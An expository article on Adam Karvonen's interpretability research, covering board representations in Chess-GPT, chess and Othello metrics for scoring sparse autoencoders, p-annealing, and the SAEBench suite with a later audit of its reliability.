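# Adam Karvonen's research on Chess-GPT and the evaluation of sparse autoencoders

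## Background, and what Chess-GPT learned about chess

Adam Karvonen is a machine-learning researcher who works on interpretability, which means studying the numbers inside neural networks to work out how they produce their outputs. He published his first chess experiments in January 2024 as an independent researcher. That April he joined MATS (Machine Learning Alignment and Theory Scholars), a research programme in Berkeley, where he worked under Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and later with Owain Evans.

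A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or a single character) that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. Researchers have long disagreed about whether this training teaches a model anything beyond which words tend to follow which.

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer and each position in the text, the network computes a list of numbers called an activation. The residual stream is the running version of this list, which each layer takes as input and updates by adding its output. A stream of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector in that space that researchers take to represent a concept.

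A researcher can find a direction for a property such as "white pawn on c2" by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict the property from weighted sums of the activation's entries. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers intervene by changing the activation and seeing how the output changes.

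A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without labels. It learns a large dictionary of vectors d_i and rewrites each activation x as

x ≈ Σ f_i d_i + b

where b is a fixed vector and the f_i are strengths of zero or more, with only a few above zero on any one input. Each dictionary entry, with its strength, is a latent. The hope is that a latent matches one concept a person could name.

### The question OthelloGPT left open

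Board games suit this kind of work because the true state of the board is known at every move. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, on transcripts of Othello games. When trained on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7% of squares, while linear probes never got below 20%. When Li and colleagues edited the activations so that the probe's output showed a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match that board.

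Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. OthelloGPT encodes discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. Changing the labels raised the linear probes' accuracy from about 75% to 99.6%, and adding a single vector to the residual stream was enough to flip a disc.

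The same architecture did much worse on a dataset of about 140,000 human championship games. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and even the nonlinear probes misclassified at least 9.4% of squares. Perhaps board representations form only on huge synthetic datasets. If so, OthelloGPT would have little bearing on ordinary language models because, as Karvonen (2024) pointed out in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, nobody can generate code by sampling uniformly from a tree of possible programs. Karvonen guessed that the human dataset was too small. Chess offered a way to test this because billions of human games are available online.

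### Training on human games

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers from random weights on 16 million games from the chess site Lichess. One had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. The input was the game record in standard notation (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 and so on), with one character per token and a vocabulary of 32 characters. Neither model received the rules or a picture of the board.

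The 8-layer model made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the 16-layer model 99.8%. Against the chess engine Stockfish 16 at its lowest level (roughly 1300 Elo), they scored 46% and 64%, counting a draw as half a win. Memorizing whole games doesn't explain these results, because in a random sample of 100 games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn.

### Reading the board and the players' skill

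For each layer *l* and each square *i*, Karvonen fitted a probe of the form

P(i,l) = softmax(A_l · W(i,l))

Here A_l is the 512-number activation, W(i,l) is a 512 × 13 matrix of learned weights, and softmax turns the 13 resulting scores into probabilities. The 13 classes are an empty square and the six piece types in two colours. He followed Nanda and colleagues in labelling pieces as "mine" or "yours", so he used one set of 64 probes for White's moves and another for Black's. He trained the probes on 10,000 games outside the model's training data and tested them on another 10,000.

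The best probe on the 16-layer model classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% on a network of the same shape with random weights. The random network serves as a baseline because a probe can score well just by learning where pieces usually stand. The 25-point difference comes from training. The board is not a linear function of the moves, so the trained network's layers must have converted it into a form that a linear probe can read. Accuracy peaked at layer 6 of the smaller model but only around layer 12 of the larger one, which is odd if one expects a network to work out the position as early as it can and use the remaining layers to choose a move.

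Human games, unlike random ones, also reflect the players' skill. Karvonen first used a probe to predict White's Elo rating between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a network with random weights. The contrast is weak because most players in the data have similar ratings. He then kept only players rated below 1550 or above 2050 and used a probe to classify them into those two groups. It was 90.5% accurate, compared with 69.3% with random weights. This task is easier than rating a typical player, but the gap suggests that the model estimates skill, which would help it predict a player's next move.

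### Deleting a piece

If the model uses this internal board to choose its moves, changing the board should change the moves. Karvonen tested this on 5,000 positions.

1. Find the model's most likely move, for example a white pawn from c2 to c3.
2. Take that pawn off a copy of the real board. The altered board is now the standard for judging legality.
3. Subtract the probe's "my pawn on c2" vector, times a scaling factor, from the residual stream at several layers. The game record that the model reads stays as it was.
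4. Sample five moves from the edited model and count how many are legal on the altered board.

Without the edit, 40.5% of the larger model's moves were legal on the altered board. Some were legal because the model sometimes samples a move by another piece. The edit raised the share of legal moves to 92.0% in the larger model and from 41.0% to 90.4% in the smaller one.

The edit changed where other pieces could go, as a real removal would, rather than only suppressing moves starting from c2. On the original board, the legal-move rate fell from 99.9% to 85.4%, which Karvonen traced to other pieces moving into the square that the deleted piece still occupied there.

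The edit was still crude. After the c2 pawn was removed, the probes' readings of the other pawns became much less distinct. When Karvonen searched for the best scaling factor separately for each move, about 98% of moves were legal, but this is an upper bound rather than a working method, because each factor was chosen using its results. His follow-up post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model* (2024), leaves open whether the remaining failures came from a primitive technique or from the model's poor internal representation of the board.

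### Adding skill

Karvonen edited skill the same way, by adding a vector to the residual stream at several layers. The vector was the model's average activation over 2,000 games by strong players minus its average over 2,000 games by weak ones. A vector built from the skill probe worked slightly less well. The model then played 5,000 games against Stockfish level 0 in each setting, some from the normal starting position and some from positions reached by 20 random moves.

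| Model and starting board | No edit | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The main claim, that the win rate rose by a factor of up to 2.6, comes from the third row, where it went from 16.7% to 43.2%. On a standard board, the same model's win rate rose by less than three percentage points. It was far easier to make the model play badly than to make it play well.

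Karvonen's explanation for the lower win rate on random boards is that Chess-GPT predicts what the players in a game would do, and players who open with 20 random moves are probably weak. His skill probe supported this, classifying 99.4% of such games as low-skill. If he is right, the model could have played better but was imitating poor players. The edit recovered about half of the lost win rate. It may not have recovered the rest because the edit was imprecise, or because the model is worse at playing from strange positions.

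### How far this amounts to a world model

Karvonen concluded that training on next-token prediction can produce a world model, meaning an internal representation of the situation the text describes. How well the evidence supports this depends on how strictly one defines "world model".

A probe that classifies 99.6% of squares correctly can still get many boards wrong, an objection that came up early. If errors on the 64 squares were independent, the probe would get 0.996^64, or about 77%, of boards entirely right. Even without independence, the average is 64 × 0.004, or about 0.26 wrong squares per board, so at most 26% of boards can contain an error, and fewer if some boards contain several. The model still makes legal moves 99.8% of the time, so presumably many of the errors come from the probe rather than the network, or fall on squares that don't affect the next move.

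Empty squares could also inflate the score because they are easy to guess, but this effect looks small in Chess-GPT. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used the model to evaluate SAEs in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. When they excluded empty squares and the initial position, the probe's F1 (a score that penalises both misses and false alarms) fell only from 0.99 to 0.98.

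The edits are stronger evidence than the probes, and later work supports them. Karvonen compared the edited model with an unedited one, so any edit of that size might have changed the model's top move. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) tested this in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, using random vectors as a control on their own 12-layer chess transformer. Deleting a piece with a probe vector raised the probability the model gave to moves that were legal on the altered board from 41.0% to 88.8%. A random vector of the same length left the model's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time. In one example, they moved two black pawns at once in the model's internal board, which left White's e4 pawn with no legal move, and the model switched to moving its d2 pawn.

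Interventions can still mislead. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) describes a direction for pinned pieces (pieces that cannot move without exposing their king) in another chess transformer. Moving activations along this direction changed the model's evaluations, but controls that included a placebo direction for a broader concept weakened the obvious interpretation. Deleting a piece is a stricter test because the edited model has to make moves that are legal on one specified board, not just change its evaluation.

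The most direct challenge comes from Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained new, larger transformers on several datasets, including Karvonen's 16 million Lichess games, and concluded that in most of these models the board a probe reads out has no causal role in predicting moves. They built an attacker that chose legal moves to make the probe misread the board. Against the model trained with ordinary next-token prediction on the Lichess games, about 81% of the illegal moves this attack provoked were also illegal on the board the probe read out, so a model using that board could have ruled them out.

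This result conflicts with Karvonen's edits less than it seems to. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the final layer. When Karvonen edited the 8-layer model one layer at a time, success peaked at 85.5% in the middle of the network and fell to 42.5% at the last layer, hardly above the 41.0% he got with no edit. By the final layer the model has mostly finished using information about the board, and what a probe finds there may well be left over from earlier layers. Their result is good evidence against assuming that the model uses whatever a probe can accurately read, but it doesn't show that the middle layers don't use the board.

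They also tested whether their models were sound, meaning that the model picks a legal move after every legal sequence of moves, and found that none was. The strongest attack searched one move ahead for positions where the model gave high probability to an illegal continuation. The same Lichess-trained model played legally 99.85% of the time in ordinary test games, but the attack succeeded against it in under 39% of games that began with familiar openings and in 86% of those that began with 60 random moves. In some of these successes, the model predicted too early that the game was over, which is understandable because 70% of the Lichess games stop before the rules end them. But Karvonen's explanation for the model's play after random openings, that it is imitating weak players, can't explain illegal moves, because weak players' transcripts contain none.

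Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, found a milder version of the same weakness even in networks trained directly to output the full position after every move. Their largest models got at least 99.95% of positions exactly right on human games, but only 96.6% to 99.0% on random legal games of matching length. Small transformers did markedly worse than recurrent networks, which carry a state from move to move. Harang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, found that large general-purpose models also lose coherence over long sequences, based on a comparison of the legal moves implied by predicted and actual chess positions.

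Chess-GPT shows that a model trained on human games can form a linearly readable representation of the board and use it, which was the project's original question. The evidence is against the much stronger claim that the model learned a faithful copy of the rules, one that holds in any position legal play might reach.

It is less clear how such a network computes the board. In *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, Mei (2025) proposes an algorithm by which a transformer trained on the same kind of game record could do this. A network may also have more than one way to find a move. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game OthelloGPT often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because cruder cues are enough when few squares are left. Editing the model's internal board still changed its moves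 in those endgames, so it seems to use the shortcut in addition to the board, not in place of it.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied the rules rather than positions. The OthelloGPT trained on synthetic games gives illegal moves little total probability, but the total grows during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Linear probes on its activations could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and could also distinguish three kinds of illegal move: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing a disc that captures nothing, and making a move that only the opponent could have made. Cao and colleagues then tried to detect violations without labels by measuring how much the activations change from one move to the next. This ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%, and the best of eight SAE types raised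 that to about 75%. The scores for legal and illegal moves overlap heavily, and nobody has yet tested whether pushing activations along these directions makes the model break a rule.

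## Scoring sparse autoencoders against known chess and Othello positions

Researchers can check a linear probe against labels, but it is hard to tell whether one SAE is better than another because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses.

Karvonen described the problem in *An Intuitive Explanation of Sparse Autoencoders*, a blog post from June 2024. Researchers mostly judged a latent by looking at the texts that activated it most and giving a "gut reaction" on whether they had something in common. To compare whole SAEs, they relied on two proxies. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Loss recovered measures how much of the model's predictive performance survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation:

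loss recovered = (H_SAE − H_0) / (H_orig − H_0)

The three H terms are the model's prediction errors with the reconstruction, with the activation set to zero, and with the original activation. A score of 1 means the error is the same with the reconstruction as with the original activation.

SAE training doesn't optimise either number directly. L0 isn't differentiable, and loss recovered is expensive to compute. The standard SAE instead minimises

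‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

where x̂ is the reconstruction of the activation x, and λ sets the weight of the second term, the L1 penalty, which pushes latents towards zero. Karvonen pointed out that the mismatches pile up. The training loss is a stand-in for L0 and loss recovered, which are stand-ins for people's judgement of interpretability, which is itself a stand-in for understanding how the model works.

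Human judgement is also noisy. In a later post, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, Karvonen notes that when crowd workers rated the latents of Google DeepMind's Gated SAE, the results were not statistically significant. Good reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on synthetic activations built from 3,200 known directions. Three common types of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, though a fourth type recovered nearly all of them in one setting.

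### Facts a program can check

Board games fall between synthetic data, where researchers know every feature, and ordinary text, where they know none for certain. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues used this in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, presented at NeurIPS in 2024. They trained more than 500 SAEs each on Chess-GPT and OthelloGPT, using the residual stream after the sixth layer.

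Karvonen and his coauthors defined a board state property as a yes-or-no fact about a position that a program can check, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 properties for which piece is on which square (12 piece types on 64 squares), and Othello has 128. For chess they added 140 properties that matter for legal moves and strategy, such as whether a piece is pinned or whether the opponent threatens a particular square.

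The scores exclude empty squares and, in chess, pieces still on their starting squares, because many of these are easy to guess from how far the game has gone. An SAE on Chess-GPT's first layer, which holds very little information about the board, scored 0.01 on board reconstruction under these rules, but 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares counted.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

Both metrics treat a latent as a detector that is on when its activation exceeds some fraction of its highest recorded activation. The team tried fractions from 0 to 0.9 and kept the best score, which usually came at 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

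A detector's precision is the share of its activations that are correct, and its recall is the share of true cases it catches. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Coverage takes the best F1 that any single latent achieves for each property g, then averages over the set G of all properties:

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g max_i F1(latent i, g)

Board reconstruction uses many latents together:

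1. On 1,000 games, find every property that each latent detects with a precision of at least 0.95.
2. On another 1,000 games, mark a property as present whenever any latent that passed this test for it is on.
3. Compare the resulting board with the real one, compute F1, and average over positions.

Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 100 positions. Latent A is on in 90 of them and in 5 other positions, so its precision is 90/95 = 0.947, its recall is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.923. Latent B is on in 20 of the 100 and nowhere else, so its precision is 1 but its F1 is only 0.33. Coverage uses A's F1 because it is higher. Board reconstruction uses only B, because A's precision is just below the cutoff. With five latents like B, each on in a different 20 positions, board reconstruction would identify the knight in all 100, but coverage without A would still be 0.33.

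Karvonen explains in his post why the team didn't also require high recall. An earlier study of OthelloGPT looked for latents with both high precision and high recall and found them for only 33 of 192 square states. Research has also found that chess experts remember realistic configurations of pieces much better than random ones, so a network might store configurations too. Chess-GPT's latent 172 fits this idea. When it is active at all, there is a 98% chance of a white knight on f3 and a 79% chance of a black bishop on g4. Above half its maximum activation, the chance of the bishop rises to 98%. A reader of the post asked whether the latent might be tracking an opening.

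### What the SAEs recovered

The table gives the best score that any SAE achieved on the piece-and-square properties.

| Game and metric | SAE on a random-weight model | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, board reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, board reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

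The SAEs clearly found something that the networks had learned in training, without being given any information about the board, but they scored lower than the probes. An appendix to the same paper reports a wider gap for chess, with 0.67 for reconstruction and 0.41 for coverage, and doesn't explain why these figures differ from the main results.

Karvonen and his co-authors took the gap as a sign that SAEs don't capture all the information in the model's activations. For reconstruction, that is plausible but not certain. If a bishop's location can be worked out only by combining several latents, none of them 95% precise alone, this method counts the bishop as missing even though the SAE has kept the information. Karvonen calls the 95% cutoff arbitrary, and he and his co-authors warn that other ways of recovering the board could give qualitatively different results.

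The coverage gap is much larger, and probably comes more from how SAEs divide up the board than from what they lose. Many latents represented configurations, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. Such a latent can be very precise and still miss most positions with a knight on f3. If the network itself stores configurations, a faithful SAE should score well below 1, and Karvonen says that nobody knows what the maximum should be. The probes can't settle this because they were trained on labels for single squares. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) similarly concludes that, in OthelloGPT, linear probes mainly detect features useful for classification, while SAEs give more insight into compositional features.

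The Othello coverage figure may also be too low. Cao and colleagues, who reused the scoring suite in 2026, found that it averages coverage over 192 properties, although 64 of them describe empty squares and always score zero. Coverage therefore can't exceed 0.667. The probe's 0.99 is above that limit, so it can't have been calculated this way. If the best SAE's published 0.52 was, that SAE averaged 0.78 on the other 128 properties, and the real gap between it and the probe would be less than half as large as it looks.

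Results on the strategic properties were uneven. The best SAE detected available en passant captures well, with a coverage score of 0.90 against 0.96 for the probe. It did badly at detecting whether the player to move could give check. The probe reached 0.93, so Chess-GPT represented this information linearly, but the best single latent reached only 0.54, barely above the 0.52 from an SAE on the random-weight model. F1 is inflated for common properties, since a latent that is always on scores 0.52 for any property true in 35% of positions. On forks and pins the SAEs scored below 0.40, but the probes also scored below 0.70, so Chess-GPT may not represent these linearly, or at all.

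High scores also need careful interpretation. The best latent for "the player to move is in check" scored a perfect 1.00, but chess notation marks a check with a plus sign. *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT* reports that when the plus sign is missing, almost none of the good check latents activate, and the model has almost a 40% chance of ignoring the check and predicting an illegal move. The latents seem to reflect what the model relies on, which is mostly the plus sign. The random-weight baseline scored only 0.13 on the same property, so comparing against it did not reveal this problem.

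### Telling dictionaries apart

The team trained SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents. L0 and loss recovered were about the same for both sizes, but the larger dictionaries scored better on coverage and board reconstruction. L0 counts the active latents, and loss recovered measures how well their sum replaces the original activation, so a larger SAE can match a smaller one on both metrics even when its latents correspond more closely to individual facts.

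The team had expected larger dictionaries to be better and took this result as support for the new metrics. Coverage gives weaker support than it appears to, because it takes the best latent for each property, so adding latents to a dictionary can never lower the score and can raise it by luck. Extra latents can lower the board reconstruction score by adding false pieces, so that metric's agreement with coverage is stronger evidence.

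The new metrics are partly consistent with the old ones. Their scores were highest around the bend in the curve of L0 against loss recovered, where an SAE reconstructs well with few active latents. Researchers already thought the best SAEs were in this region.

### Shrinkage and p-annealing

The same paper introduced p-annealing, a way to train SAEs that counters shrinkage, a side effect of the L1 penalty that makes latents too weak. If a latent's correct strength is a, training chooses the strength f that minimises (a − f)² + λf, which is f = a − λ/2. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measured shrinkage by keeping the same latents active in an L1-trained SAE and re-optimising only their strengths. The strengths rose by nearly a quarter on average, which closed 91% of the SAE's reconstruction gap.

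Other researchers had already changed the SAE's design to avoid this. The Gated SAE, from *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), separates selecting which latents are on from estimating how strong they are, so the L1 penalty mainly affects the selection. The TopK SAE, from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents and drops the L1 penalty.

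p-annealing keeps the standard design and changes the penalty to

λ Σ f_i^p

With p = 1 this is the L1 penalty, and as p approaches 0 it approaches L0, the number of active latents. At p = 1, one latent of strength 4 and two of strength 2 both give a penalty of 4. At p = 0.2, the single latent gives 1.32 and the pair gives 2.30, so training favours using fewer latents. Making a strong latent stronger also adds little to the penalty at p = 0.2, where going from 4 to 8 adds only about 0.2, compared with 4 at p = 1.

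Starting with a low p doesn't work well, because the optimisation problem is then non-convex and training tends to get stuck in poor solutions. The team therefore kept p at 1 for the first 10,000 steps, then lowered it steadily to 0.2 by the end of training. Changing p also changes the size of the penalty, so they rescaled its coefficient at each step:

λ_new = λ_old × Σ f_i^(p_old) / Σ f_i^(p_new)

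The sums run over recent batches of activations, which keeps the penalty about equally strong before and after p changes. With a constant λ, the penalty was far too weak early on, and the results were worse than with a fixed p.

The paper credits the idea to Benjamin Wright, Claudio Mayrink Verdun and Samuel Marks. Wright ran the first experiments with p below 1, led the implementation and developed the rescaling. Karvonen built the board-game infrastructure and designed the metrics with Marks and three others.

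Standard SAEs trained with p-annealing consistently beat those trained with a constant L1 penalty, on both the old metrics and coverage. The comparison with Gated SAEs is less clear. The paper describes p-annealing's coverage as comparable in one place and clearly better in another, and Gated SAEs sometimes had higher loss recovered. Gated SAEs also need 50% more computation per forward pass, so p-annealing would still be more efficient if the two performed equally well.

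Both methods reduced shrinkage by similar amounts, but the main reason for the better chess scores was more likely a better choice of latents. The chess SAEs' reconstructions were only about 2% too small, compared with about 20% in Othello. Coverage also measures each latent against its own maximum, so shrinking all of a latent's activations by the same factor wouldn't change the score.

### From board games to language

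Karvonen and his coauthors acknowledge that researchers choose the properties, so an SAE gets no credit for finding a real concept that nobody listed. They also say that the metrics apply only to chess and Othello, that comparable ones for language remain hard to build, and that a good score doesn't show that the latents are useful for any further task.

Other researchers have also used the metrics on board-game models. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) uses coverage to score a different kind of network trained on chess. When Cao and colleagues compared eight types of SAE on OthelloGPT at roughly equal L0, board reconstruction ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, so one can infer little from sparsity alone about how much of the board an SAE makes readable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* (2026) instead evaluates SAEs on large synthetic datasets with correlated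 and hierarchical features. All the true features are therefore known, but they are not features that a trained network learned to represent.

In one early test, SAE rankings did not carry over from board games to language. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bussmann, Nabeshima, Karvonen and Nanda tested the Matryoshka SAE, whose dictionary has nested parts that each reconstruct the activation. On Chess-GPT, it scored about the same as older SAE types at an L0 of 150 or less, and slightly worse above that. They suggest this is partly because the model is small, since 150 active latents is a lot for a 512-dimensional residual stream. In *SAEBench* (2025), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues then compared seven SAE types on language models, including p-annealing, and the Matryoshka SAE came first on five of eight metrics.

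## SAEBench: eight metrics, their results and their reliability

The chess and Othello metrics don't carry over to ordinary text. SAEBench, which Karvonen led with Can Rager and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, instead tests SAEs on concepts that already have labels, such as a person's profession, and adds some measures that need no labels. Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the older proxies, reconstruction and sparsity, can mislead. An SAE with unlimited latents could give every possible activation its own latent, so it would reconstruct activations perfectly at an L0 of 1 but give no insight into the model.

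| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model can write a description of a latent and then use it to predict which new texts activate that latent |
| Sparse probing | How accurately a classifier can detect a labelled concept, such as a text's language, from a single latent |
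| RAVEL | Whether editing latents changes one fact about an entity (the country Paris is in) and leaves others alone (the language Parisians speak) |
| Feature absorption | How much of a general concept has moved out of its own latents and into more specific ones |
| Unlearning | How far suppressing latents lowers accuracy on hazardous-biology questions without harming other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether zeroing a few latents rids a classifier of a misleading cue |
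| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether zeroing one concept's latents harms the detection of that concept only |

### Absorption, step by step

Suppose an SAE has one latent for words starting with S and another for the word "snake". Both should be active on "snake", but training rewards using few active latents, so the SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to the snake latent's vector and leave the S latent off. The S latent might then activate on 95% of words starting with S but miss an arbitrary 5%. A person looking at the examples that activate it most strongly would probably never notice.

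SAEBench measures this as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for each first letter on the model's activations. The probe's direction for S serves as the true one.
2. Find the latent that best detects S-words. Add another only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. These are the main latents for S.
3. Take new S-words that the probe classifies correctly, and measure how much the main latents contribute along the probe's direction.
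4. Where they contribute less than the activation itself contains, add up what other latents contribute in that direction, and divide by the total from both groups.

If the S latent contributes 1 on "snake" and the snake latent contributes 3, the absorption score for that word is 3/4. The final score is the average over all words the probe classified correctly.

### Removing a misleading cue

SCR starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong lesson. In one case, the training texts are biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so a classifier trained to tell the professions apart also picks up gender. A second probe, trained to detect gender, identifies the latents most closely tied to it. SAEBench sets these to zero, 20 of them in the main results, and tests the classifier on biographies with all four combinations of gender and profession. The score is

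SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

where A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy before the change, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.81 and the ideal is 0.95, SCR is 0.21/0.35 = 0.6, so zeroing the latents closed 60% of the gap.

TPP extends the idea to several classes at once. It zeroes the latents for one class, say dentists, and measures how far the accuracy of each class's classifier falls. The score is the fall for the dentist classifier minus the average fall for the others. If the dentist classifier's accuracy falls by 0.20 and the others' accuracy falls by 0.02 on average, TPP is 0.18.

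Both metrics set latents to zero because this is a stricter test than pushing them up or down. Pushing a few latents hard can change a model's behaviour even when many others also carry the concept, but zeroing them removes the concept only if no other latents carry it.

### What the comparison found

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They used activations from middle layers of two open language models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. They trained all the SAEs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

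SAEs with better reconstruction did not reliably score better on other metrics. Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK, which works like TopK but fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of inputs, came first on loss recovered. It was followed by TopK, JumpReLU (which learns an activation threshold for each latent), Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and the standard SAE. P-annealing ranked below the Gated SAE, which it had roughly matched on board games, but it consistently beat the Gated SAE on absorption.

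P-annealing did better in *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025), which measures how differently latents respond to contrasting stories about the same subject. P-annealing and TopK scored highest of the six SAE types compared, which did not include Matryoshka. CE-Bench's scores have a rank correlation of 0.71 with SAEBench's automated interpretability scores. This agreement is weaker evidence than 0.71 suggests, because Gulko et al. tuned a sparsity penalty to increase it. Without the penalty, the correlation was 0.55.

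Matryoshka SAEs led on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, mostly at L0 values between 40 and 200. They owe this to a change in the training loss, which for a BatchTopK version is

Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

plus a small term that keeps latents in use. Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, and in the main Gemma experiment m takes the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. If an early S latent stayed off on "snake" because a later latent covered that word, the small dictionaries would reconstruct "snake" badly, and the loss would go up.

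*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* illustrates this with a model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which was active on "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", because a separate latent did so instead. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept both the general and the specific latent. On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK, but the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

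Increasing the dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability. It worsened absorption for every SAE type, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and lowered SCR for most of the others. SCR still fell for most types when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents they zeroed from 5 to 500, so the decline doesn't seem to be only a result of zeroing 20 latents, which alters a smaller share of a larger dictionary. Larger dictionaries may have needed more training than they got, since every size was trained on the same number of tokens.

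No single L0 suited every metric. Lower values often improved interpretability, while higher values improved reconstruction and scores on RAVEL and TPP, and reduced absorption. Karvonen and colleagues considered an L0 of 50 to 150 a reasonable compromise. They found that Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and similar concepts only weakly.

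### Chanin's audit

In May 2026, Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench who had helped build its absorption metric, published an audit of the suite titled *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* The audit covers most of the metrics but leaves out absorption, which diagnoses one particular fault, and unlearning, which needs chat models.

One test scored the same SAE five times, changing only the random seed. RAVEL's main score and automated interpretability barely changed. TPP with 20 latents zeroed averaged 0.045, with a standard deviation of 0.016. By Chanin's formula, two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by about 0.06 for the gap to be reliable, which is more than the average score. SCR was much steadier, averaging 0.263 with a standard deviation of 0.008.

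A metric can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also used SynthSAEBench, a synthetic test by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. It has 16,384 known features in a 768-dimensional space, many arranged in trees where a specific feature can be active only if its parent is. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data and compared each metric's ranking of them with a ranking by how well their vectors matched the true directions. Sparse probing did fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on features that the SAEs had room to learn. TPP with ten latents zeroed showed almost no correlation (−0.03).

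SCR's correlation was 0.65 with ten latents zeroed, but it turned negative at 50 and reached −0.64 at 500. Even at ten, a perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. A likely reason is that a perfect SAE keeps the misleading cue in very few latents, so zeroing ten also deletes information that the classifier needs. An SAE that spreads the cue over ten latents would do better on this test.

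In the remaining test, Chanin followed four SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, as each trained on 1.5 billion tokens. A useful metric should generally rise during training. TPP fell for all four SAEs when 50 or more latents were zeroed, but rose for three of them at 20, the setting used in SAEBench's main results. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even with ten latents zeroed. An earlier result had also cast doubt on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a language model with random weights scored higher on it than SAEs trained on the finished model. They cautioned against comparing the two, because the classifiers for the random model were less accurate to begin with.

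Chanin then trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each, varying only the number of nested dictionaries used in each training step. Of 34 scores, counting different settings of a metric separately, only seven reliably separated the four versions. Four of these were basic measures related to reconstruction. The other three were RAVEL's main score and two settings of an expanded, 113-dataset sparse probing test that SAEBench added after publication. The four versions may be about equally good, in which case a metric should not separate them. But researchers usually compare small changes like these, and on nine scores a different version came first in each of the three runs.

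Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP, although they detect some faults that other metrics miss. When Chanin shuffled the vectors in an SAE so that its latents pointed in the wrong directions, both scores fell to about zero. Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores stayed the same, because they depend only on when a latent is active, not on its direction.

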